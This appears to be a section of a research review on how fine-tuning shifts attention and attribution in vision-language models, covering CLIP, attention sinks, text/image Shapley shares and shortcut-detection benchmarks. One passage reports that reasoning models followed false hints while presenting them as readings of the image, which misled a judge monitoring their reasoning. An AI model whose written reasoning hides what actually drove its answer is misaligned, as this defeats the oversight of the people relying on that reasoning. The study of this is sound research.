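A second study, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026), traced the direction of the change in entropy to the later half of the encoder. In all 84 runs analysed this way, the total change had the same sign as the change in the last six of the twelve layers. Averaging over all layers can hide how large the change is in the later ones. Under full fine-tuning on the pets dataset at the highest learning rate, entropy in the last layer fell by 18.5%, while the first four layers stayed within 1.8% of their original values.

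Xia's explanation is that attention follows how the evidence is spread across the picture. Land use is visible in the texture of a whole satellite tile, while a pet's breed is visible only in the animal. Xia stated this before testing two more datasets. If it was right, attention should broaden on pictures of textures and become more concentrated on traffic signs. Attention in the late layers broadened in seven of eight configurations for textures and in none of eight for traffic signs. This is good evidence that the task matters, although the pattern was weaker in a CLIP model with smaller patches, where attention on the pet pictures broadened in three of six configurations.

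More concentrated attention is not always better. Answering a question about the mug's colour requires attention to one small region, but answering "Is the desk tidy?" requires attention to the whole desk. Entropy also doesn't depend on where attention falls. Attention concentrated on the laptop has the same entropy as attention equally concentrated on the mug, so these studies can't show whether attention shifted towards the right object. They also measured attention weights instead of attributions to an answer, and Xia treats these weights as descriptive and makes no causal claim.

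Nearly the same change in entropy can also accompany very different changes in the model. On EuroSAT, the full fine-tuning and LoRA configurations with the best validation accuracy raised entropy by 0.99% and 0.98%, respectively. The fully fine-tuned model kept 41.2% of its original zero-shot accuracy on a general image dataset, while the LoRA model kept 86.4%.

### What could account for the disagreement

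The choice of base model can't fully explain why the two main studies disagree, because both included OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. For that model, the median share of attribution inside the named object's box rose by 5.7 points after caption training, while the derived percentage of ImageNet pictures with valid evidence fell by 2.1 points after standard training on labels. These results are much closer than the papers' main conclusions suggest, but the changes are still in opposite directions, and the studies differ in several ways at once.

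| | Moeller and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Captions that describe a scene | One class label per image |
| Explained output | Contribution of one word to the similarity score | Score for the correct class |
| Attribution method | Second-order integrated gradients at a late layer | Attention multiplied by its gradient |
| Summary | Median share in the box, over all pairs | Correct answers with at least half of the heatmap on the object |

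The metric has the clearest effect. Including all images, instead of only those the model answers correctly, removes more than half of the average fall in the label study and turns it into a rise for the dogs. This change doesn't remove the large falls on CalTech-101 or the fall with the second heatmap method, so newly correct answers explain only part of the disagreement.

The label study partly tested the effect of the training objective. One of its settings kept CLIP's pretraining objective, the same kind that Moeller and colleagues used, but replaced captions with class names. Average trustworthiness was 67.95%, close to the 67.01% under standard fine-tuning. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the derived percentage of all images with valid evidence fell from 83.1% to 78.6%, a larger drop than under standard fine-tuning. The pretraining objective alone is therefore not enough to move attribution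 towards the object.

The type of label is therefore a good candidate explanation. A caption such as "a red mug beside a laptop" names two objects, and the model has to distinguish it from captions about other scenes. With the single label "mug", anything that tends to appear near mugs can help the model predict the label, including the laptop and the kitchen tiles. But neither study trained the same model on the same photographs once with captions and once with single labels, so this explanation remains untested.

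Attribution also depends on the choice of target score, and linear probing provides indirect evidence of this. Linear probing leaves the encoder's attention unchanged, yet the derived percentage of ImageNet pictures with valid evidence fell by 4 to 7 points in all four models, more than under standard fine-tuning. The fall must come from the new class score, which changes the gradients that multiply the attention. The model may now rely more on the background, if the new layer gives more weight to background features. The fall could also come partly from comparing different kinds of score, since the original model is scored by similarity to a class name and the probed model by a classifier's output. Scoring both models in both ways would help separate these possibilities.

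Wang and colleagues found a fall with both of their heatmap methods, but Moeller and colleagues measured the rise only with their own method. They compared its scores with those of several other methods, but not before and after fine-tuning in the same model. The choice of method can matter more than the training. For the LAION model after fine-tuning on COCO, a simplified gradient method put the median share inside the box at 32.5%, compared with 71.1% for Moeller and colleagues' method. The simplified method also did much worse on their deletion tests, which is a reason to trust it less, but no one has checked whether it would show the same rise.

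The learning rate probably isn't the main cause. Moeller and colleagues let it rise to $10^{-5}$, the value Wang and colleagues used for standard fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. In that setting, doubling the rate changed trustworthiness by only 0.3 points. Xia's results came from a much wider range of learning rates, so a larger difference could still matter.

This could be tested directly by training one copy of ViT-B/16 on COCO photographs with captions, another on the same photographs with class labels, and a third with shuffled captions as a control. Computing both groups' attributions on all the test photographs, over several seeds, would show whether the disagreement came from the training text or the measurement.

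### Few measurements on generative models

There is little evidence on this for generative models that answer questions, and some studies only show pictures. *MedBLIP* (2025) used BLIP to write captions and compared attention maps from the base model and its fine-tuned versions for one chest X-ray. The base model's attention was diffuse, while the fine-tuned models attended to the lungs when they wrote "pleural effusion". Some of them still wrongly reported an effusion on only one side or exaggerated the severity, so better-placed attention did not guarantee a correct description.

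Other papers, such as *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* and *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), measured attention to the whole image, not to particular regions. That attention rose after reinforcement learning.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, measured how well models' attention matches the relevant image regions. Their benchmark has 1,000 images and 31,433 masks that mark the evidence for objects, colours, textures, actions and other concepts. They gave each model an image with a fixed caption and compared the attention from each concept's words with the mask. One of their scores, average precision, is high if the pixels inside the mask get more attention than those outside. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned to improve visual grounding in their outputs.

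| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Average precision, before and after | Pointing accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VLM-R1 | 27.5 → 27.7 | 34.6 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-R1 | 28.4 → 28.6 | 35.6 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ViGoRL | 28.4 → 28.6 | 35.6 → 35.9 |

These changes are far smaller than the differences between models, whose average precision ranged from 15.0 to 31.2. Random maps scored 5.8. The comparison is clean because the captions were fixed, so both versions processed the same words. But the models were reading captions instead of answering questions, so attention during an answer could have changed without affecting these scores. Chen and colleagues also chose attention over two other explanation methods because it agreed best with the masks, which makes it the most plausible of the three but not necessarily the most faithful.

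Even a direct reward for attending to the right regions had little effect on attention. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward attention to the objects mentioned in each step. A separate model located those objects, and the reward depended on two attention heads in layer 22.

Berger and colleagues ran the models from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 written chains of reasoning, to separate changes in attention from changes in wording. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the mentioned regions was 0.462 for both models. Across all heads in the layer, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a small but statistically significant change. The model had earned the reward mostly by writing differently. Its reasoning became about a third shorter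 and referred to larger regions, which attention is more likely to fall inside. Scoring each model only on its own text could have made this change in wording look like a change in attention.

Berger and colleagues also trained a version without the attention reward, which would make a good control, but their before-and-after attention figures don't include it. The small rise across the layer could therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

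Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring reliance on a region in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each of 500 questions, they hid the part of the picture needed to answer it and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple computer-generated scenes, the drop was 28.05 after ordinary fine-tuning on worked reasoning and 59.85 after training that also rewarded attention to the image. On questions about charts, the drops were 15.64 and 44.23.

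The difference suggests that the kind of fine-tuning affects how much a model relies on the relevant region. But the test compared only fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning raised or lowered that reliance relative to the base model. It also lacked a control for general sensitivity to masking, such as hiding an irrelevant region. Running the base model on the same 500 questions, hiding each kind of region in turn, would address both problems.

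## Does fine-tuning move attribution from prompt wording to the question, and from text to image?

In the mug example, 20 points of attribution moved from the template words to "colour" and "mug", which are also part of the text. This does not imply a shift from text to image, because a model can stop relying on the template and start relying on the word "mug" without using the photograph any more than before.

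No published study appears to have measured whether fine-tuning shifts attribution from template words to question words in a visual question answering model, so there is no real figure to compare with the invented 20 points. The nearest evidence comes from language models without images. For example, Ciaperoni and colleagues found a rise for the word "mild", but that result comes from a single prompt.

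*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared the language model LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. It measured how much attention changed when an instruction was added to a sentence. Attention changed in all three models, especially in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the change faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna, and a noise prefix did not produce this growth. If an instruction such as "Answer in one word" counts as part of the template, fine-tuning can make a model more sensitive to template wording, the opposite of the pattern in the mug example.

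### Why template words score highly

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Much of that weight goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the input. The usual example is the first token of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that this token carries no information about the input, because in most generative models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

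Without any training, Zhu and colleagues changed one layer so that the first token, which acts as an attention sink, could gather information from the whole prompt. Attention then moved from that token towards content words, and the models did better on multi-step reasoning tasks. Attention can therefore move from template to content words just because the sink holds different information.

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, received the most attention despite carrying little meaning. Image tokens received far less, although they made up most of the input. *MINT* (2025) compared attention to the system prompt, the image, the question and the text already generated, and also found that the system prompt received the most.

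*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* suggests that a few anchor tokens collect information from the rest of the input, and that deeper layers read it from them. Template tokens that come after the question, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, may work this way. A system prompt placed before the image can't, because its tokens cannot attend to anything that comes later. So high attention on the opening tokens may carry no evidence, while high attention on the closing tokens may indirectly carry evidence from the mug.

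Methods based on masking or gradients can also give the template a high score because it sets the form of the answer. Suppose the template includes "Answer in one word", and the base model gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "white" 0.20. Without the instruction, the model is more likely to begin with "The", and the two probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.02. The log-probability of "red" drops by 2.3, so the instruction gets a large attribution. This attribution is faithful, since the model did use the instruction. But "red" is three times as probable as "white" in both cases, so the instruction contributed nothing to the choice of colour. Its attribution would be zero if the target score were the difference between the two logits.

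Fine-tuning on one-word answers would teach the model to answer in one word with or without the prompt template's instruction to do so. The share of the answer's log-probability attributed to the template would then fall, even if the model had learned nothing about the subject of the questions. Placebo fine-tuning on shuffled answers should produce a similar drop, so it is a good control for any claim that fine-tuning shifted a model's reliance from the template to the question.

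### Question words as shortcuts

Attribution to the question words can also rise without visual grounding. The word "banana" suggests "yellow", so a model can rely heavily on it and ignore the image. The invented scores below are for the answer "yellow" to a question about a yellow banana, with the word "banana" and the image each present or hidden.

| Input | Shortcut model | Grounded model |
|---|---|---|
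| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Word only | 2 | 0 |
| Image only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the word | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0 | 1 |

The grounded model uses the word to identify the object and the image to determine its colour, so the attribution is split between the two. If the base model scored 0 in every row, fine-tuning would raise the word's attribution by 2 in the shortcut model but by only 1 in the grounded model, so the worse model would show the larger shift towards the question.

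### Dividing credit between text and image

*MM-SHAP* (2022), by Parcalabescu and Frank, introduced a measure of this balance. It computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every text token and image patch, and takes the text's share of the total absolute value:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

The image's share, V-SHAP, is 100% minus the text share. In the banana example, the text share is 100% for the shortcut model and 50% for the grounded one. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so it can be used to compare two models of different accuracy on the same inputs.

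Parcalabescu and Frank first applied it to encoder models, which score how well a sentence matches an image. Some were balanced, while others leaned towards text or image. They also compared versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks, using captions from VALSE, which tests whether models can tell correct captions from slightly altered ones. The average text share was 62.4% for the version trained on visual question answering and 56.0% for the version trained to find the object that a phrase describes. The kind of fine-tuning seems to matter, but without the base model's figure we can't tell which version's text share changed, or in which direction. The question-answering version also rejected every correct caption, so its text share describes a model failing at a task it wasn't fine-tuned for.

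For generative models, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) extended the measure in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* They compute Shapley values for each answer token, divide them by that token's total absolute value, and average over the answer before taking the shares. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters, on 100 examples from each dataset. For answers to visual questions, the text shares were:

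| Model | Text share |
|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% |
| BakLLaVA | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% |

The generative models look far more text-centred than the encoders, but part of the gap may come from how reliance is measured. They need a longer prompt, and its wording counts as text. An instruction about the answer's form would therefore raise the text share, and fine-tuning that made the instruction unnecessary would lower it. Averaging over all answer tokens also gives filler words as much weight as the word that names the colour. Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into more and smaller patches when the text is long, usually 36 for these models and 16 for the encoders, so that longer text doesn't get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

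### What a higher image share can hide

The same four models relied more on the image when they explained their answers. The text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points, and fell further when the models reasoned before answering than when they explained an answer already given. Yet all four answered less accurately when they reasoned first, though mPLUG-Owl3 only slightly so.

A higher image share can be misleading, partly because it is calculated from absolute values. If each of 36 patches raises or lowers the score by 0.01 at random, together they add 0.36 to the image's total, even though their net effect is close to zero. A model that became more sensitive to irrelevant patches would therefore appear to rely more on the image.

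Images also contain attention sinks, which are a further problem for measures based on attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found them in seven of ten models. At the layer where they were strongest, they held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, compared with at most 12% in the other three models. These tokens carry little information about the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that they are nearly identical from one image to another, with a similarity above 0.95 before the language model has processed them.

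Visual sinks appear to come from the language model. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that they activate the same internal dimensions as text sinks in the underlying language model. In the 2026 comparison, visual sinks received 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model. Fine-tuning the language model alone might therefore change how much attention the sinks receive.

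An increase in the image's share of attention could hide a drop in attention to image tokens other than attention sinks. Suppose the image gets 40% of total attention before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards, but the sinks' share of that image attention grows from 30% to 60%. The other image tokens then fall from 28% to 20% of total attention. A report of the image share should therefore list the sinks separately.

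### What FRAMES-VQA found before and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of text and image before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, and tested it on nine other datasets. Their measure of modality importance is a token's attention to the question divided by its attention to the image. It treats all question tokens alike, so it can't show a shift from template words to question words.

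They also measured how unusual each test example was by its distance from the average training example, scaled by the spread of the training data. They computed this distance separately for the model's representations of the question, the image, and the two together. A high correlation between the question distance and the joint distance means that an unusual question tends to produce an unusual joint representation.

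Besides ordinary LoRA and linear probing, Huang and colleagues tried several methods meant to keep a model robust. LP-FT starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes further. FTP and SPD limit how far the weights can move from their original values, SPD only in selected layers. WiSE-FT averages the base and fine-tuned weights, which lowered accuracy here compared with ordinary LoRA. For the base model and the other five methods, the results were:

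| Training | Question–joint correlation | Image–joint correlation | Question ÷ image attention, from question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | 0.32 | 2.37 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.89 |
| Linear probing | 0.61 | 0.26 | 2.10 |
| LP-FT | 0.63 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| FTP | 0.58 | 0.34 | 2.72 |
| SPD | 0.51 | 0.17 | 1.93 |

Every fine-tuning method strengthened the correlation between unusual questions and unusual joint representations, while the correlation for images barely rose or fell. If we convert the average ratios into shares, the image received roughly 30% of the question tokens' attention before fine-tuning, 35% after ordinary LoRA and about 27% after FTP. The ordinary LoRA model would therefore seem to rely more on the image if judged only by its attention, but less if judged only by the correlations. Neither measure shows whether the answers depend more on the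 image.

In the linear probing row, the ratio fell from 2.37 to 2.10, which is puzzling because linear probing should leave attention unchanged. Perhaps Huang and colleagues also trained adapters, or the comparison differed in some other way. Until someone explains the drop, changes of about that size in the other rows should be interpreted cautiously.

The choice of test examples affected the ratio nearly as much as ordinary LoRA did. In the base model, the ratio was 2.37 for examples close to the training data and 1.93 for distant ones. FTP had the lowest image attention from question tokens but did best on the three datasets least like the training data, with an average accuracy of 41.95% compared with 37.77% for ordinary LoRA, so more attention to the image was not necessary for robustness.

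Fine-tuning can also directly target the balance between text and image. An attention weight depends on how well one token's query vector matches another's key vector. *MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that image keys and text keys form separate clusters, and argues that queries shaped by language training match the text keys more easily. Its version of LoRA uses separate branches for image and text keys and penalizes the distance between the two clusters. After training, attention from text to image rose in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, especially the early ones, and the method matched or beat ordinary LoRA on every benchmark reported for the three models.

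The attention comparison includes only the method and the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the rise ordinary LoRA would have produced. The method also didn't always preserve what the base model could do. After training with it on one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 33.13% on another set, compared with 32.93% for ordinary LoRA and 36.92% for the base model.

Fine-tuning may improve a model's answers without improving its image features. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA on questions about diagrams. Accuracy improved, but simple probes recovered about as much information from the model's internal states as before. The model may have learned to use image information it already had, which would fit a shift from text to image. It may also have learned the expected form of the answers, and the probes can't distinguish between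 these possibilities.

### The format of the question changes where the model looks

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Tinted Frames* that a model distributes its attention differently when only the format of a question changes. They rewrote 10,000 questions about everyday photographs in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice formats. They traced attention through Qwen2.5-VL-7B by multiplying its attention matrices layer by layer, with an added term for the information each token keeps from the previous layer.

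Attention on the region containing the target object was 19% for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no and about 13% for multiple choice. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions also drew less total attention to the image and more to sinks. The formats began to differ in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22, where image and text information mix. Rewording the question itself changed attention about three times as much as changing the appended instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

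If researchers tested a base model with multiple-choice questions and its fine-tuned version with open-ended ones, they could see a six-point gain on the target from the change in format alone. Fine-tuning on yes/no questions might also change attention only for that format, so testing both models in all three formats would be worth the extra runs.

The change in attention somewhat affected the answers. Fan and colleagues raised attention to either the whole image or only the target region in the yes/no and multiple-choice runs, matching its level in the open-ended runs, and measured the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

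| Attention raised on | Everyday photographs | Small details, yes/no | Small details, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | about 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| The target region only | about 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

On everyday photographs, moving attention to the right part of the image helped, but increasing attention to the image as a whole hardly did. This is direct evidence that the image share alone is a poor measure of how well a model uses the image.

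Fan and colleagues call the change in attention the principal cause of the errors, but the gains look small for a principal cause. When the format changed, several models got wrong more than 15% of the questions they had answered correctly in the open-ended format. That rate covers only questions the model got right in the open-ended format, so it leaves out any it got right only in another format.

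Their remedy adds eight learnable tokens to the end of yes/no and multiple-choice prompts, without changing the model's weights. Training on 10,000 examples rewards correct answers and penalises differences from open-ended prompts in how much attention the model gives the image and how that attention is distributed. Across five models and seven benchmarks, scores rose in 27 of 35 cases, stayed the same in three and fell in five. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 66.95% to 69.53% on the small-details benchmark but fell from 71.50% to 68.77% on a test of visual illusions and hallucination.

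The full method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 62.45% to 64.03%, but a control run without the attention penalty reached only 62.61%, which supports the role of attention. The tokens are a trained part of the prompt template, so template wording that carries no evidence about the picture can still help a model find that evidence.

### Models trained to reason at length

Some developers release two variants of a model, an "instruct" version that answers directly and a "thinking" version trained to write out its reasoning first. *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, compared the two variants of Qwen3-VL at two sizes. The thinking models paid more attention to the image but located the relevant objects less precisely. Most of that attention came while they were reasoning. Correct and incorrect answers differed in the amount of attention but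 not in its precision, which seems hard to reconcile with the steering results of Fan and colleagues.

The two variants in each pair don't process the same text, so comparing them isn't a true before-and-after comparison. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) notes that the thinking mode of Qwen3-VL adds a marker to the prompt so that the model always writes out its reasoning. The thinking model's answer therefore follows a different prompt template and its own long reasoning text.

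The timing of attention is also unsettled. Sinha and colleagues found that models often attended directly to the image only when they gave the answer, although larger models were more balanced. The two findings may be compatible if one counts attention per token and the other counts it in total. For example, if 500 reasoning tokens each put 5% of their attention on the image and five answer tokens each put 20% on it, each answer token attends to the image four times as much as each reasoning token, but the reasoning tokens account for 96% of the total attention to the image.

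In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) looked at answers instead of attention. They measured the net gain from reasoning, the fraction of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrects minus the fraction of initially right answers that it overturns. They used mathematics problems in several versions, from one with the full problem in text to one with everything in the image.

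The thinking models of Qwen3-VL gained more than the instruct models, but their gains were largest when the text held most of the information and shrank towards the picture-only version of the problems. The instruct models' gains were small but grew as the problems became more visual. InternVL3.5's thinking mode gained about equally across problem versions, and slightly more on the visual ones. Training to reason therefore seems to have improved Qwen3-VL's use of text more than its use of images, even though the thesis found that the thinking models it studied paid more attention to the image.

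A second experiment added a false hint to the picture-only problems, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was B. The picture contained the whole problem, so any effect of the added text showed reliance on the hint. Most kinds of hint moved the models towards the wrong answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then asked another model to judge from the written reasoning whether each answer had come mainly from the text or the image. The judge did worse on the thinking models, whose long explanations often included the hint in what looked like a reading of the picture.

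The instruct models in this experiment came from the older Qwen2.5-VL family and were not matched to the reasoning models, so the difference may not come from reasoning training alone. The difference is still a reason not to treat a fine-tuned model's longer description of an image as evidence that its answer came from the image.

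## Can attribution methods tell which evidence a model has learned to use?

Nobody knows in advance which evidence an ordinary model relies on, so its heatmap can't be checked against a correct answer. One solution is to train two models that must rely on different evidence, then test whether an attribution method can distinguish them. If it can't, then finding a shift, or no shift, between a base model and its fine-tuned version is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning changed what the model relies on.

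### Twin models that count red squares

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair in *GridVQA-X*. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares are the targets, and the blue circle is the anchor, which fixes where to look. Questions have up to three anchors and ask either how many objects there are or whether one exists. Some involve no spatial relation, such as "Is there any red circle?"

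A program generates the grids, so it can also output a mask of every target and anchor. Belsare and colleagues treat these objects as the only correct explanation, arguing that no change to any other object can affect the answer. Removing another object can't affect the answer, but recolouring one can. For example, recolouring a green square to the left of the blue circle red would raise the count.

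The two training sets differ in where the program puts the other objects. In the shortcut set, no red squares lie outside the area the question asks about, so a model can ignore "left of the blue circle", count every red square and always be right. The spatial set adds red squares outside that area, so the shortcut gives the right answer only 36% of the time.

With several anchors, a model might also ignore just one of them. Let $V_i$ be the area that satisfies the condition for anchor $i$. For each anchor $k$, the program puts at least one lookalike of the target in

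$$C_k = \Big(\bigcap_{i\neq k} V_i\Big)\setminus V_k,$$

the area that meets every condition except the one for $k$, as long as that area isn't empty. A model that ignores anchor $k$ then counts too many objects. On crowded grids with two anchors, ignoring either one gave the right count only 16% to 17% of the time.

Belsare and colleagues trained the same architecture, a transformer called MDETR, on each set. Both models first learned to draw boxes around the objects in the question and then to answer it. The two models behaved as intended. The spatial model got at least 98% on every type of question. The shortcut model got 100% on its own kind of grid but 49% on grids with lookalikes. On sparse grids with lookalikes, it got 8% of two-anchor counting questions right when the question named both colour and shape, but 100% of the questions that only asked whether one kind of object was present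 or how many there were.

Three of the methods tested produce heatmaps. DIME separates what the image and the text contribute alone from what they contribute together, MultiSHAP computes Shapley values for pairs of words and image patches, and MultiViz uses gradients. The table gives the share of attribution that falls on targets and anchors, and the overlap between the outline of the highlighted area and the mask. The DIME shares and all the overlaps are averages of the published results for sparse grids.

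| Method | Share, spatial model | Share, shortcut model | Overlap, spatial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The shares that MultiViz and MultiSHAP give the two models can't show that these methods are unable to expose the shortcut, because each model's share comes from its own grids. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the methods can't expose it, since MultiViz gives both models the same share and MultiSHAP gives the shortcut model the higher one.

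The shortcut grids contain no lookalikes, so a model that counts every red square there relies on exactly the targets, which lie inside the mask. A perfect method would give both models a share close to 1. The only difference it should find is that the anchors lose attribution in the shortcut model, which the share can't show because the mask includes both anchors and targets.

It is fairer to compare the two models on the grids with lookalikes, where the shortcut model's attribution should spread to the red squares outside the area. Belsare and colleagues ran the shortcut model on those grids too, but the shares they emphasize come from the other comparison.

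The low scores for the spatial model are better evidence against the methods. MultiSHAP highlighted lookalikes that the model had correctly left out of its count, and its average share on sparse grids was 72% for counting questions but 47% for questions about whether an object exists. This may be because Shapley methods also run the model with the blue circle hidden. In those runs, "left of the blue circle" means nothing, and the model may count every red square instead. The lookalikes would then affect the output, though they don't in the intact picture.

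Two other methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, each give a single score for how much a prediction depends on combining image and text. EMAP's score was about 60% for the shortcut model. Belsare and colleagues call this score a hallucination, but the shortcut does combine the two, because the words determine which objects to count and the image determines how many there are.

They also expected the score to rise with the number of anchors in the spatial model. Between one anchor and three, it fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for EMAP and from 0.92 to 0.63 for InterSHAP. The drop could come from a fault in the methods or from the questions used. With three anchors on a sparse grid, 37% of cases have a correct count of 1, so a guess that ignores the image does fairly well and leaves less for the interaction to explain.

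### A shortcut added in steps

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a shortcut in image classifiers, which take no question. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. They added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in each set, with one colour per class, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. The more training images had the block, the less accurate the classifier was on images without it. Attribution to real concepts, such as blond hair, should fall as this accuracy falls, so the two should correlate positively.

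The paper's own method, Hide and Seek, uses a vision-language model to find images that show a concept and the patches where it appears, then hides those patches and records how far the class probability drops. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the classifier's internal activations. PCBM trains a simpler model to predict the classifier's outputs from concept scores, then uses that model's weights as attributions.

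| Method | Correlation, COCO-Stuff | Correlation, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| PCBM with CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Only Hide and Seek had the expected sign on both datasets. The paper gives the number of shortcut rates as four in one place and eleven in another, but the significance levels it reports are consistent only with eleven.

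The test suits Hide and Seek particularly well because it compares the average size of attributions across classifiers, and a drop in probability has the same scale in every classifier. The weights of an imitation model can't be compared this way. In the ResNet-18 version of PCBM, the weights on CelebA were largest when every training image had the block and accuracy on clean images had collapsed. A method could rank the concepts correctly within each classifier and still fail the test. Even a good result shows only that the classifier relies less on the listed concepts, without identifying the coloured block that replaced them.

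In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the classifier under audit with two reference models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex. For each model, they rank the regions of each image by attribution and take each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited classifier's ranking resembles that of the sex predictor, it may be relying on the same cues, even ones that people can't see. With a fixed grid, though, each region has to show roughly the same thing in every image. That is a reasonable assumption for chest X-rays but not for desks photographed from different angles.

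### Chest X-rays in which an edit changed the answer

Another approach is to take existing models and keep only the cases in which an intervention has shown what they rely on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with three sets of X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" and kept it for a given model only if three conditions held:

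1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the image.

This left 3,940 cases across six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues then turned each method's heatmap into boxes and compared them with the experts' boxes. They measured overlap as the area the two sets of boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The table shows the average overlap on direct answers for six of the 11 existing methods and for their own method, MedFocus.

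| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best overlap of the six methods on two datasets, but perhaps because its boxes are so large. They contained essentially all of the marked area, but only 39% of their own area was relevant on ImaGenome and 8% on VinDr-CXR. A box around almost the entire X-ray would give much the same result.

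The scores also depend heavily on the brightness threshold that turns a heatmap into boxes. Tuning it for each method and model on separate questions raised the average overlap of integrated gradients from 13.2% to 26.4%. Occlusion rose only from 20.4% to 25.8%, so integrated gradients overtook it. Both stayed well below MedFocus, which scored 37.9%.

Low overlap between an attribution map and the boxes experts drew doesn't always mean that the map is unfaithful, because the model may need only part of the marked region. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion highlighted was inside the experts' boxes, but the highlighted area covered only 37% of the marked area.

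MedFocus works with whole anatomical regions. It matches the X-ray to an annotated reference image to find 11 regions, such as the left lung, and refines their outlines with a segmentation model. It then blacks out the box around each region $c$ and adds up the drops in the log-probability of the original response's tokens:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

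Here $x$ is the X-ray, $q$ is the question and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the X-ray with the box blacked out. MedFocus uses the region with the largest $\Delta_c$ as the explanation. It also tries a few combinations of regions, such as both lungs, and returns the whole image if $\exp(-\Delta_c)$ never falls below 0.75.

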